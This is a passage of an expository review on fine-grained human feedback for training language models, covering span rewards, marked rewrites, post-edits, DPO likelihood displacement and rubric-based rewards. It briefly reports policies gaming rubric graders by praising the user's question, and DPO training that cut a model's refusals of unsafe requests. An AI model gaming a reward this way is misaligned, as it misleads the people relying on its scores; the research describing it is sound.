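Span feedback adds human information about where the faults are, and it also gives the policy rewards earlier. A second experiment by Wu and colleagues tests only the timing. They trained GPT-2 to be less toxic using an existing toxicity detector. One version scored the finished text. The other scored the text after every sentence and rewarded the change in score. These changes add up to the finished text's score, apart from a constant, so the second version contains no new human judgment.

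Sentence rewards still worked better than one reward at the end. They cut toxicity, averaged over the worst of four outputs per prompt, from 0.192 to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for the single reward, and kept the text more fluent. The outputs were at most 48 tokens long, though, and the team tuned the two versions separately.

Much of the later work uses passage-level rewards without human marks. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) learns sentence rewards from people's choices between whole answers. A sentence's reward is the model's score for the text through the end of that sentence, minus its score for the text before the sentence. The model adds up these rewards using learned weights, and training fits the total to people's choices. The weights matter because, if they were equal, the sum would reduce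 to a single score for the whole answer.

Qiu and colleagues' reward model beat a whole-answer model by 2.7 points on RewardBench. A policy trained on the sentence rewards won 58.5% of comparisons against one trained with the whole-answer model, but only 51.4%, close to a draw, after a correction for length. They also tried a shortcut that used the differences between an ordinary reward model's scores for partial answers. The main method beat this shortcut 76.5% of the time. They suggest that a reward model trained on complete answers misjudges incomplete ones.

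Other methods differ mainly in where the passage scores come from. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides an existing whole-answer reward among sentences and then tokens, with no new annotation. *SD-GRPO* (2026) adapts GRPO to long outputs from models that process images, and checks each segment against its own reference text. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) rewards partial progress on math problems, using one reference solution for each. On extremely hard problems, the policy improved with this method but made no progress when only the outcome was rewarded. Much of the benefit that Wu and colleagues attributed to detailed feedback may therefore come from the timing of the reward, which doesn't require annotators.

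### From marks to rewrites

CH-Wang and colleagues used the marks to produce better answers without a reward model. They had GPT-4.1 write demanding questions about restaurant and other business reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers, then sampled two answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in both answers and ticked reasons from a list, such as "It's too wordy" or "It flags an important caveat or potential pitfall". Then they chose the better answer.

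The same Llama model then rewrote the answer from left to right, fixing one disliked passage at a time. Suppose an annotator of the long ibuprofen answer disliked the flat sentence about occasional use and, further down, a wordy passage on blood tests. The first rewrite would change only the sentence, and the second would also shorten the passage. This would give two training pairs, with the first rewrite preferred to the original and the second preferred to the first. The method produced 1,303 pairs from 277 answers.

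Marking passages added little work, probably because most of the time goes into reading. The full procedure took 455 seconds for two answers, compared with 419 for a plain choice. It yields about ten training pairs instead of one, but the team warns against simply counting pairs, since some may be more useful for training than others.

The next table compares models trained on different pairs. A 400-point lead in Elo, a rating system used in chess, means about ten wins for every loss. The intervals show how far each model is from the best one according to the human judges.

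| Training pairs | Elo, human judges | Difference from the best, 95% interval | Elo, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Plain choices | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| Original and first rewrite | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Original and final rewrite | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Stepwise, same number of pairs as the others | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
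| Stepwise, all pairs | 1634 | – | 1629 |

The stepwise model's 169-point lead over the model trained on plain choices implies that people would prefer its answer about 73% of the time. The interval runs from 51% to 81%, so the human judgments only just establish a lead. They came from 40 prompts and 263 comparisons among seven models, or about a dozen for each pair of models. Judgments by a model on 138 prompts give a lead of 253 points, with an interval of 207 to 291. This is much stronger evidence of a lead if the model judge's preferences match people's.

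### What produced the gain?

The comparison with plain choices wasn't quite fair. Before preference training, all the other models were fine-tuned on the final rewrites. The plain-choice model wasn't, because plain choices produce no rewrites. A model with only this fine-tuning scored 1377, slightly below the starting model. But the fine-tuning could still have made preference training more effective, so a fair comparison would require a plain-choice model that had it too.

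A bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody rewrote the answers without the marks. The rewriting model saw the question, the source document and the annotator's complaints, and it might have improved the answers nearly as much if someone had simply asked it to. CH-Wang and colleagues mention generating the marks with a language model as future work. Putting the marks in random places would be an even more informative test. If random marks worked as well, the benefit would come from training on revised answers, and it would be unnecessary for people to locate the faults.

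The results also give no clear sign that small steps help. One big rewrite did about as well as the stepwise pairs, and the team calls the difference statistically insignificant. Which passages the pairs cover seems to matter more. Training on only the first fix in each answer scored 1435 with the model judge, while an equal number of fixes from anywhere in the answers scored 1602. Perhaps a model that sees only the first fix learns mostly about openings. (The step size also affected the training method. DPO can break down on nearly identical texts, so the models trained on rewrites used a variant.)

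The marks were fairly coarse. Annotators highlighted about 115,000 words in 1,448 passages, or roughly 80 words each, which is usually several sentences. They marked nine times as many disliked passages as liked ones, and the liked ones produced no training pairs. The experiment is therefore almost entirely about fixing faults. The answers came from an 8-billion-parameter model and had nearly five faults each. Two strong answers would have fewer faults to fix, and much of the difference between them might lie in what each does well.

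### Do people mark the same passages?

All four annotators worked on 100 of the items. They agreed moderately on which answer was better (kappa = 0.47), but hardly at all on the exact passages or the reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues don't regard this as a defect, because the annotators weren't asked to mark every fault. One could leave out a passage that another marked and still agree that it was bad. In their view, the annotators marked different real faults, and collecting more marks shows the range of what people care about.

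The same figures would appear if people read a long answer, felt vaguely dissatisfied and highlighted something more or less at random. The improvement in the trained model doesn't rule this out, because the rewriting might have helped wherever the marks fell. Researchers could test this by showing each annotator the others' marks, mixed with some fake ones, and asking which to keep. Annotators should keep most of their colleagues' marks if those marks identify real faults, but treat them much like the fakes if they were made at random.

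In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) ran almost exactly this test on machine translation. Professional translators in that field often use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which they mark each error and label it by type and as major or minor. A formula then adds up the penalties for the errors. On a first pass, two translators' marks overlapped at only 0.31 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Riley and colleagues then had translators review existing marks without knowing who had made them.

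| Marks under review | Kept as they were | Changed | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The translator's own | 81–83% | 6–8% | 10–11% |
| Another translator's | 62–67% | 12–13% | 21–25% |
| Fake marks | 13–25% | 4–5% | 71–82% |

Each range covers two language pairs, Chinese to English and English to German. Translators clearly treated a colleague's marks differently from fake ones. They also added new marks, more than half as many as they had received, and even when reviewing their own marks they added another 30–41%, so much of the initial disagreement came from missed errors. Some of it was noise, since translators deleted a tenth of their own marks and more than a fifth of their colleagues'. The fake marks were probably easy to spot, because each labelled one or two random words a major error, but one translator still kept 79% of them.

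This supports the idea that annotators notice different real faults, at least for professionals comparing a translation with its source. Dislike of a chatbot's answer is more a matter of taste. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used a similar review on a task with more room for interpretation, in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items that earlier annotators had disagreed about and explained each label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own.

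The annotators upheld 89% of their own explanations, and a majority of their colleagues upheld 83%, so most of the disagreement was legitimate. Yet on 38% of the items, at least one label had no explanation that its own author still accepted. It takes this second look to separate the mistakes in a dataset from the honest variation.

Training can also avoid depending on exact boundaries. Workers in the study by Wu and colleagues rarely agreed on where an error began and ended, but they agreed 83% of the time on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and 92% of the time on whether a sentence had a factual error. About half of the parts contained the first kind of error, so chance agreement would be roughly 50%, and 83% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.66. The team used these results to choose the length of text each reward model would score.

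### Marking errors or picking the better translation

Translation researchers have compared marking with choosing more directly than anyone has for chat answers. Figures in *MQM-APE* (2024) indicate that translators agree better when they mark errors than when they give a translation a single number. Comparing marking with a choice between two translations is a harder test of marking.

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same professional translators judge the same translations in three ways. The translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, and only said which of two was better, with ties allowed. The team deliberately paired systems of similar quality, so the study is useful evidence on close pairs. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,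 which is interpreted like kappa.

| | Marking one at a time | Marking side by side | Choosing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Marking one translation at a time did worst, mainly because people were inconsistent. When two translations contained the same error, translators often marked it in one and missed it in the other, which created a false difference between them. For Chinese to English, they marked shared errors the same way only 27% of the time, against 68% when they saw the translations together. People seem to need a comparison to mark consistently, and the annotators in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues could see both answers. Practice could also explain part of the improvement, since the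 one-at-a-time marks date from 2023 and the rest from 2024.

Marking added little to deciding which system was better. All three methods ranked every pair of systems the same way, except for one English–German pair where the plain choices showed no significant difference. Choosing also costs about a third less than marking one translation at a time. Song and colleagues warn that plain choices can miss subtle differences because they produce many ties, but their results are mixed. For one of the closest Chinese–English pairs, the plain choices separated the systems clearly (p below 0.001), while neither kind of marking did (p of 0.28 and 0.23). Nobody knows the true quality of these systems, so the choices may reflect a real difference in style that error marks missed, or a shared bias.

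## What can a model learn from people's edits?

A mark shows where a translation is wrong, but it doesn't supply the right words. Many companies have translators supply them by correcting machine translations before publication, which is called post-editing. The companies usually discard the machine's version. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* that it is worth keeping, because the two texts together show a preference for the corrected one.

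In an ordinary comparison, someone has to decide which of two existing texts is better. That can be hard if one translation is more fluent and the other more faithful, and Kreutzer and colleagues found in 2018 that such choices can be less reliable than ratings. An editor starts with one text and writes the second to improve on it, so the preference comes before the second text. Berger and colleagues call this preference reliable "by construction".

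### Is the edited version always better?

The argument shows only that the editor meant to improve the text. In translation, the editor usually succeeds. The German machine translations in this study averaged 94.5 out of 100 on XCOMET-XXL, an automatic measure of translation quality, and the post-edits averaged 97.0. But a translator can check every change against the source text, while most people who edit a chatbot's answer have no comparable reference.

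People may also edit an answer to suit their own needs or wishes. Suppose the woman with the sore knee has already spoken to a pharmacist, so she deletes the advice to ask one before copying the answer into her notes. The shorter version is better for her, but someone who doesn't want to hear about kidney damage might delete the same sentence. Both edits produce the same pair, and a model trained on many such pairs would learn to leave out a useful warning.

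In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) expect users' edits to be of reasonable quality because users need the result themselves. That is a good reason to expect users to put in effort, but their edits may still not suit anyone else.

### Three ways to train on an edit

Misra and colleagues analyse three uses of the same edit. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the model's answer and $y'$ the edited version.

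The simplest use of an edit is imitation. Training raises the probability of $y'$, as if a person had written it from scratch, and ignores $y$. Another use is to apply DPO to $y$ and $y'$ as an edit pair. The amount the user changed can also serve as a penalty, commonly measured by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. A second model learns to predict this penalty for new answers, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to lower it.

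Edit distance measures how much work the user did better than it measures how serious the fault was. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" gives a distance of 1, while putting a paragraph into bullet points may give 30.

Which use works best depends partly on how much a single edit fixes. Misra and colleagues write $\gamma$ for the smallest chance that a user turns an answer straight into the best possible one. They prove that

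$$\lVert q\circ\pi - \pi_\star \rVert \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\,\lVert \pi - \pi_\star \rVert$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_\star$ is the best policy, and $q\circ\pi$ is the distribution of texts after users edit the policy's answers. The bars measure the distance between two distributions. If $\gamma$ is 0.2, up to 80% of the distance to the best policy may remain after an edit. A model that imitates the edits perfectly still has this error, however many edits it is trained on.

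DPO on edit pairs doesn't have this floor, because it needs only the direction of the improvement. But the pairs have to cover the kinds of answers the trained policy will produce. Learning from the cost needs the fewest examples when the cost is easy to predict and the starting model already produces good answers fairly often.

The guarantees for imitation and for pairs both assume that users edit in a consistent direction:

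$$\frac{q(y' \mid x,y)}{q(y \mid x,y')} = \frac{\pi_\star(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}$$

The theory assumes that if the best policy would write $y'$ four times as often as $y$, users turn $y$ into $y'$ four times as often as they do the reverse. Under this condition, edit pairs follow the Bradley–Terry model, and occasional careless edits do no lasting harm. The theory can't handle consistently harmful edits, though, because it defines the best policy as, roughly, the one whose answers users change least. If most users delete a warning, that policy leaves it out.

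Misra and colleagues had one language model play a user with hidden style preferences who edits another model's summaries and emails. A "strong" user corrected the text for all of the preferences, and a "weak" user for only some. The team collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each type of user, trained policies on them, and tested every policy with the strong user. The table shows how much editing each policy's answers still needed, relative to their length, so lower is better.

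| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Edit pairs (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO losses added | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choice among the three policies during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

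On summaries, imitation helped a lot with the strong user's edits and hardly at all with the weak user's, as the theory predicts. DPO worked better with the weak user's edits, but training with it on the strong user's summaries gave worse results than no training. Adding the two losses worked far better on summaries than using either alone, though on emails DPO alone was as good or better.

The method in the last row trains all three policies and gradually favours whichever has needed the least editing so far. It had the smallest worst-case gap from the best method, at 0.159, but adding the losses together was almost as good, at 0.161. The DPO policies tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the team trimmed repeated text before scoring. The team didn't test learning from the cost, because its version of that method was too hard to implement.

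### Working out why someone made an edit

The two tasks come from Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, who used edits without training the model. In their framework, PRELUDE, a language model infers the user's unstated preference from past edits and writes it down in plain words, in an attempt to recover the reason behind a judgment.

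The CIPHER algorithm keeps a list of past tasks with the preference inferred from each. For a new task, it finds the most similar past ones (one or five in the experiments), merges the preferences inferred from them into a short description and adds that to the prompt. If the user then changes the answer substantially, the language model generates a preference that would explain the changes, and CIPHER adds it to the list.

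GPT-4 simulated the user, with different preferences for different kinds of documents, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a tweet with emojis for the abstracts of scientific papers. Across 200 tasks, CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with no learning. A model given the true preferences would have reduced it by 86% and 94%. Inferring one preference from all the past edits and applying it everywhere increased the editing of summaries by about 20%, so it matters which situation each preference came from.

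The written descriptions were often wrong. In the version that did best on summaries, the description was closest to the correct hidden preference only 48% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The evidence from real people is also limited. Seven evaluators compared CIPHER's summaries with those of the best rival method, and the majority preferred CIPHER's in 11 of 15 pairs.

Still, this approach suits personal edits well because users can read and correct the description, and one person's dislike of warnings doesn't change the model for everyone else.

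### Post-edited translations

Berger and colleagues tested imitation and edit pairs on human edits. They trained Tower-Base, a multilingual language model, on 7,000 English–German and 9,290 English–Russian examples, each with a source text, a machine translation and a post-edit. For the pairs, they used identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two versions instead of an ever larger one. The scores below come from XCOMET-XXL.

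| Training | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| Imitation | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| Edit pairs (IPO) | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| Both losses added | 97.51 | 93.73 |
| Imitation, then edit pairs | 97.48 | 94.40 |
| Imitation, then both losses added | 97.57 | 94.76 |

Edit pairs alone may not be enough, as the Russian column shows. Before training, the model often translated its instructions instead of the source text. An edit pair teaches it to rank one decent translation above another, which doesn't help much if it is unlikely to write either.

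Imitation has a different weakness. It raised the probability not only of the post-edits but also of the machine translations, which the model never saw in training, because the two texts were so similar. Training on pairs afterwards separated their probabilities. On the German test set, the model gave the post-edit a higher average probability than the machine translation in 58% of cases before training, 62% after imitation and about 70% after imitation followed by pairs.

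The gains from the pairs were modest, at most about 1.2 points over imitation alone. No people judged the translations, and the team chose when to stop training with a metric from the same family as the one used for scoring. A separate metric, MetricX, gave broadly the same ranking, which makes the result more believable.

In the German results, training with IPO alone made the machine translations less likely, as intended, but it unexpectedly made the post-edits less likely too.

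### When only one word changes

Suppose the long ibuprofen answer says "An occasional ibuprofen is always fine for your knee", and a pharmacist changes "always" to "usually". Treat each word as one token. Let $c$ be everything before the changed word, and let $z_1, z_2, \dots$ be the words after it, starting with "fine". DPO depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of the two versions:

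$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{edited})}{\pi(\text{original})} = \underbrace{0}_{\text{before}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(\text{usually}\mid c)}{\pi(\text{always}\mid c)}}_{\text{the change}} + \underbrace{\sum_i \log\frac{\pi(z_i \mid c,\text{usually},z_{<i})}{\pi(z_i \mid c,\text{always},z_{<i})}}_{\text{after}}$$

DPO then subtracts the same quantity for the frozen copy and multiplies the result by $\beta$.

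The words before the change are the same in both versions and have the same context, so their terms cancel. *TAB-PO* (2026) points out that their contributions to the training update cancel too, so the pair gives no direct signal about those words. The words after the change are also the same, but their context differs. The model may give "fine" a higher probability after "usually" than after "always", so these terms don't cancel. DPO will therefore adjust the probability of "fine", even though the pharmacist didn't change that word.

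DPO may well adjust the probability of an unchanged word in the wrong direction. Suppose an edit changes "always" to "usually" and keeps the next word, "fine", to which the model gives a 90% chance after "usually" and a 70% chance after "always". DPO pushes the probability of "fine" up after "usually" and down after "always". The push on a word's internal score is proportional to one minus the word's probability, so the upward push has strength 0.1 and the downward push 0.3. Because the two contexts are nearly identical, both pushes act on much the same part of the model. If they overlapped completely, the net push would be −0.2, and "fine" would become less likely in both versions.

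Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, prove a version of this for a simplified model. After one small step of DPO, the words before the change keep their probabilities, the new word becomes more likely, and the later words become less likely. The proof assumes that the model was at least as confident of those later words in the preferred version as in the rejected one. The longer the shared ending, the more the probability of the whole edited text falls.

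They also trained a small model, GPT-2, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the preferred answer was just "Positive" and the rejected one "Negative", the preferred answer became more likely. When both answers continued with "sentiment", the preferred answer became less likely, and its likelihood fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

This can happen with DPO because its loss depends only on the gap between the two versions. If the edited version falls from a probability of 0.20 to 0.10 and the original from 0.10 to 0.01, the edited version goes from twice as likely as the original to ten times as likely, even though both have fallen. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same pattern in a small model trained on ordinary dialogue preferences, so the pattern isn't limited to edits.

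### Where the lost probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Since probabilities add up to one, other answers must become more likely. This is harmless if those answers are just as good, and the general success of DPO suggests they often are.

But sometimes they are much worse. The team trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never" as a reply to a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. They argue that training moves the model along the difference between its internal representations of the two words. Because both words express negation, that shared meaning largely cancels out, and what is left can point towards an unrelated or even opposite word.

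A more realistic experiment shows that training on pairs of good answers can make a model worse. Razin and colleagues wanted to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more reliably. They sampled two answers to each request, preferred refusals to other answers, and used a reward model to break ties. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were already refusals. After DPO on these pairs, the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

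The number of words that differ poorly predicted which pairs cause displacement. A score based on the similarity of the model's internal representations predicted it well, and keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised the refusal rate. So a short edit doesn't necessarily cause displacement. But that comparison used separately written answers, so it is weaker evidence about texts that differ by a single word.

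Researchers have proposed several losses for such pairs. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) adds an imitation term that makes the preferred text more likely, and the combined loss in the translation study adds such a term to IPO. DPOP, which Yuan and colleagues include in their comparison, adds a penalty only when the preferred text becomes less likely than it was at the start of training. Razin and colleagues found that adding an imitation term to DPO prevented the fall in refusals, but that removing the similar pairs raised refusals more.

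Other losses treat the tokens differently. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses Levenshtein distance to find the tokens that differ and gives them extra weight based on the model's confidence. The loss in *TAB-PO* further raises the probability of any preferred token in which the model has low confidence, including those before the change. *GAW-PO* (2026) weights the rejected tokens according to whether penalising them would also make the preferred text less likely. In the ibuprofen example, that should protect "fine" while still discouraging "always".

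### Feedback from one person, edits from another

The largest of these collections of human edits is the companion to HelpSteer3-Preference. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, recruited more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries and regions and split them into critics and editors. Three to five critics wrote two to ten sentences about how helpful an answer was and why. The team sent the three critiques that agreed best to the editors, who revised the answer and summarised their changes. This produced 14,461 edited answers.

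Dividing the work shows why an edit was made, as long as the editor follows the critique. Early on, many editors didn't follow it and changed whatever they thought needed changing. These edits made answers 122 characters shorter on average, while good edits left the length almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues suspect that some editors deleted text because that takes less work than writing it. They had many of these answers edited again. They also used a language model to compare each critique with the editor's summary, and dropped critiques that the editor had apparently ignored.

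The team then trained one model to write critiques and another to edit. After training by imitation, the editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the critique named clear faults. Wang and colleagues think this happened because human editors keep most of the original words, so a model that copies its input predicts most of the tokens correctly. Other editing models trained to imitate light edits could have the same problem.

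To stop the copying, the researchers made pairs that ranked a good edit above either an edit that ignored the critique or an unchanged copy. They trained a reward model on these pairs and used it for reinforcement learning, after which the copying stopped. The bad edits were useful because they showed the model what to avoid.

One model drafts an answer, a second criticises it and a third revises it. This raised the score of Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct on Arena Hard from 85.0 to 87.0. When that model criticised and edited its own answers, it scored 84.6. An editor trained by imitation scored 86.4 with critiques and 84.5 without them. These differences are small relative to the margins of error, which are about 1.5 points, and on the easier AlpacaEval prompts the editor did better without critiques. The critiques probably help with hard requests, but the evidence is weak.

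The system scored 92.7 on Arena Hard as of 5 March 2025, ahead of DeepSeek R1 at 92.3 and OpenAI's o1-preview at 90.4. It drafted eight answers, gathered about 16 useful critiques of each, revised all eight drafts and picked the best. Picking the best of 16 unedited drafts took about as much computation and scored 88.5, while the edited answers scored 91.0 with the same selection model. A newer selection model added the last 1.7 points, so critiques and edits account for about 2.5 points of the 4.2-point lead over unedited drafts.

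A model judges the answers in Arena Hard, so the team also asked people to compare the full system's answers with the original model's. Among 44 valid comparisons, the system's answer was better in 16, worse in 7 and about the same in 21. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would arise by chance about one time in eleven.

A model could also learn from the edited answers to answer better on its first attempt. Training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to imitate them raised its Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 88.8, but much of this gain probably came from copying a stronger model's drafts. The model that wrote those drafts gained less, rising from 85.0 to 88.4.

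### Are excellent answers worth editing?

Wang and colleagues excluded answers from editing if most annotators had called them "not helpful", because these needed a complete rewrite, or "perfectly helpful", because nobody could meaningfully improve them. A model can therefore learn a lot from the dataset about repairing a decent answer but almost nothing about improving an excellent one, which is a serious gap if the aim is to learn from two strong answers.

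Professional writers' edits suggest that strong answers can still be improved. In *Can AI Writing be Salvaged?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu hired professional writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs of creative prose by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The writers agreed on seven kinds of fault, including clichés and unnecessary exposition, and the three models' prose was about equally flawed. When experts later compared versions, they mostly preferred paragraphs that other experts had edited.

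That last result matters because people asked to edit may change things just to have done the job. GPT-4 also made unnecessary edits when Gao and colleagues told it to edit. It changed every answer, including those that already met the user's preferences, so they had to add a separate check on whether an edit was needed. If the professional writers had only been swapping one good phrase for another, other experts would have had little reason to prefer the edited versions.

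So experts still find faults in fluent prose, and can fix them to the satisfaction of other experts. It is less certain whether ordinary raters miss those faults, because experts also made the comparisons. Ordinary readers might notice the same clichés, or not mind them. The two studies also used different standards, since an answer about ibuprofen can be helpful and still be full of stock phrases. A more informative study would have specialists edit the answers that HelpSteer3 left out, then have both specialists and ordinary raters choose between the original and edited versions without knowing which was which.

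## How does a rubric become a training reward?

A rubric describes what any answer to the prompt should contain, whereas an edit shows how to improve one answer. Rubrics therefore apply even to answers that the policy hasn't written yet, which makes them convenient for reinforcement learning, where every new answer needs a reward.

### From a checklist to a number

Someone first writes the criteria for a prompt and gives each one a weight. The table shows a possible rubric for the ibuprofen question and how the long answer (A) and the short answer (B) do on it.

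| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys | 3 | yes | yes |
| Says that it can work against the blood-pressure tablet | 3 | yes | yes |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | 2 | yes | yes |
| Mentions a blood test | 1 | yes | no |
| Names a symptom that needs help the same day | 1 | no | yes |

A rubric grader then decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The reward is the weight that the answer earns, divided by the total weight. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write this as

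$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if answer $y$ meets it and 0 otherwise. A earns 9 of the 10 points. B also earns 9, so both get a reward of 0.9.

Suppose a GRPO group contains A and B, which both score 0.9, and two weaker answers that score 0.7 and 0.5. The advantages are about +0.9, +0.9, −0.3 and −1.5. Training reinforces A and B equally, although one lacks the warning symptom and the other lacks the blood test. If all four answers scored 0.9, the policy would learn nothing from them, which becomes a problem once most answers are strong.

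Gunjal and colleagues divide by the total weight to make rewards comparable between prompts with different rubrics. With GRPO the division has no effect, since all the answers in a group share the same total and GRPO rescales their rewards. Gunjal and colleagues also point out that checking a math answer against the known solution is the special case of the formula where the rubric has one criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a study in which training on known solutions for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

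The grader can also give each criterion a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, uses scores from 0 to 4 and combines them with the same weighted average. It also rewards format, citations and tool use.

Smaller models often struggle to apply a long rubric, so some developers train the grader too. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) had several leading models apply each rubric to sample answers and kept the median credit for each criterion. It then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller grader to match these results. The grader had to extract the right value from the answer if a criterion depended on a checkable value, and give the right credit if the criterion was fuzzier.

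### Separate verdicts or one score?

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. They also tried implicit aggregation, in which the grader sees the answer and the whole rubric and gives a single holistic score from 1 to 10. The grader decides how much each criterion matters and can consider things the rubric leaves out. It might score A below B because of "An occasional ibuprofen is fine", although none of the five criteria covers that sentence. But a score of 7 doesn't show which criteria A failed.

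As a middle course, the grader in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reads the whole rubric at once but returns a separate verdict on each item. This takes much less compute than one request per criterion, though the verdict on one item may affect the next, like a halo effect.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object that a sum can give quite different sets of verdicts the same reward, as it does for A and B. They also argue that fixed weights show how much a criterion should count, but not how well it distinguishes the answers that the policy is currently writing. Their alternative comes from exam scoring. In the standard version of that model, the chance that an answer meets criterion $j$ is

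$$P(c_j = 1) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta - b_j)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the quality of the answer, $b_j$ is the difficulty of the criterion, and $a_j$ is how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones. A network predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the text of the prompt and the criterion. Under this standard version, the resulting reward is again a weighted sum, with $a_j$ as the weights. A and B would then tie only if the blood test and the warning symptom separated answers equally well.

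The method assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality. That seems doubtful for a rubric that rewards both thoroughness and brevity. A criterion can also be important but do little to distinguish good answers from bad ones, for example if both are about equally likely to omit a safety warning.

### Faults, vetoes and criteria that interact

The rubric above has no criterion for A's most questionable sentence. The rubric's writer could add a negative criterion, "says that she can take ibuprofen without checking first", worth −3. If the score is still divided by the sum of the positive weights only, A falls to (9 − 3)/10 = 0.6 and B stays at 0.9. Or the writer could reword the criterion as "avoids saying that she can take ibuprofen without checking first", worth +3. Then A gets 9/13, or 0.69, and B gets 12/13, or 0.92.

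Unless the developer rounds negative totals up to zero, GRPO treats these two sets of rewards identically, because one is a shifted and stretched copy of the other and GRPO removes both the shift and the stretch. The wording therefore matters mainly because it affects how reliably the grader judges the criterion.

Gunjal and colleagues call such criteria pitfalls. They use the positive wording in the weighted sum, with a weight of 0.9, but at least one of their published examples breaks this rule. A pitfall for a question about treating severe acidosis reads "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection", so an answer that leaves the risks out would earn the 0.9. When the team removed the pitfalls from training, the test score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make, but confusing wording may also have contributed.

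Some faults are too serious for other merits to make up for. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, handle these with vetoes, which cancel the whole reward. They give zero to any answer that opens by praising the user's question or comments on its own quality, because policies learn to collect points with such phrases. With a veto on unqualified reassurance, A would get 0 instead of 0.6. But a single mistaken veto also reduces a good answer's reward to zero, so vetoes suit faults that the grader can recognise easily.

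Huang and colleagues also describe three milder changes to the weighted sum. Credit for one quality can level off past a certain point, which encourages the policy to improve on other qualities. A nonlinear function can widen the differences among high scores. The reward can also depend on combinations of criteria. For example, a warning about the maximum dose of paracetamol is useful only in an answer that suggests paracetamol, but a weighted sum would credit it in any answer.

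*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* deals with such combinations by merging 20 to 30 narrow items into two to five broader ones. The paper also describes a stricter version in which an answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every item in the group. If the first two ibuprofen criteria formed a group worth 6 points, an answer that mentioned the kidneys but not the tablet would get 0 instead of 3.

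Grouping criteria can also show gains in a weak area that the total score would obscure. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) groups criteria by the capability they test and tracks progress on each capability during training. On science questions, this method raised scores by up to 7.43 points over the starting model.

### Rubrics against direct scores

Gunjal and colleagues mainly compared rubric rewards with direct scores from a model judge. Their experiment therefore tests whether the same model gives better rewards with a rubric than without one. They did not compare rubrics with a preference reward model or with fresh human choices, so the experiment doesn't show whether rubrics can replace preferences.

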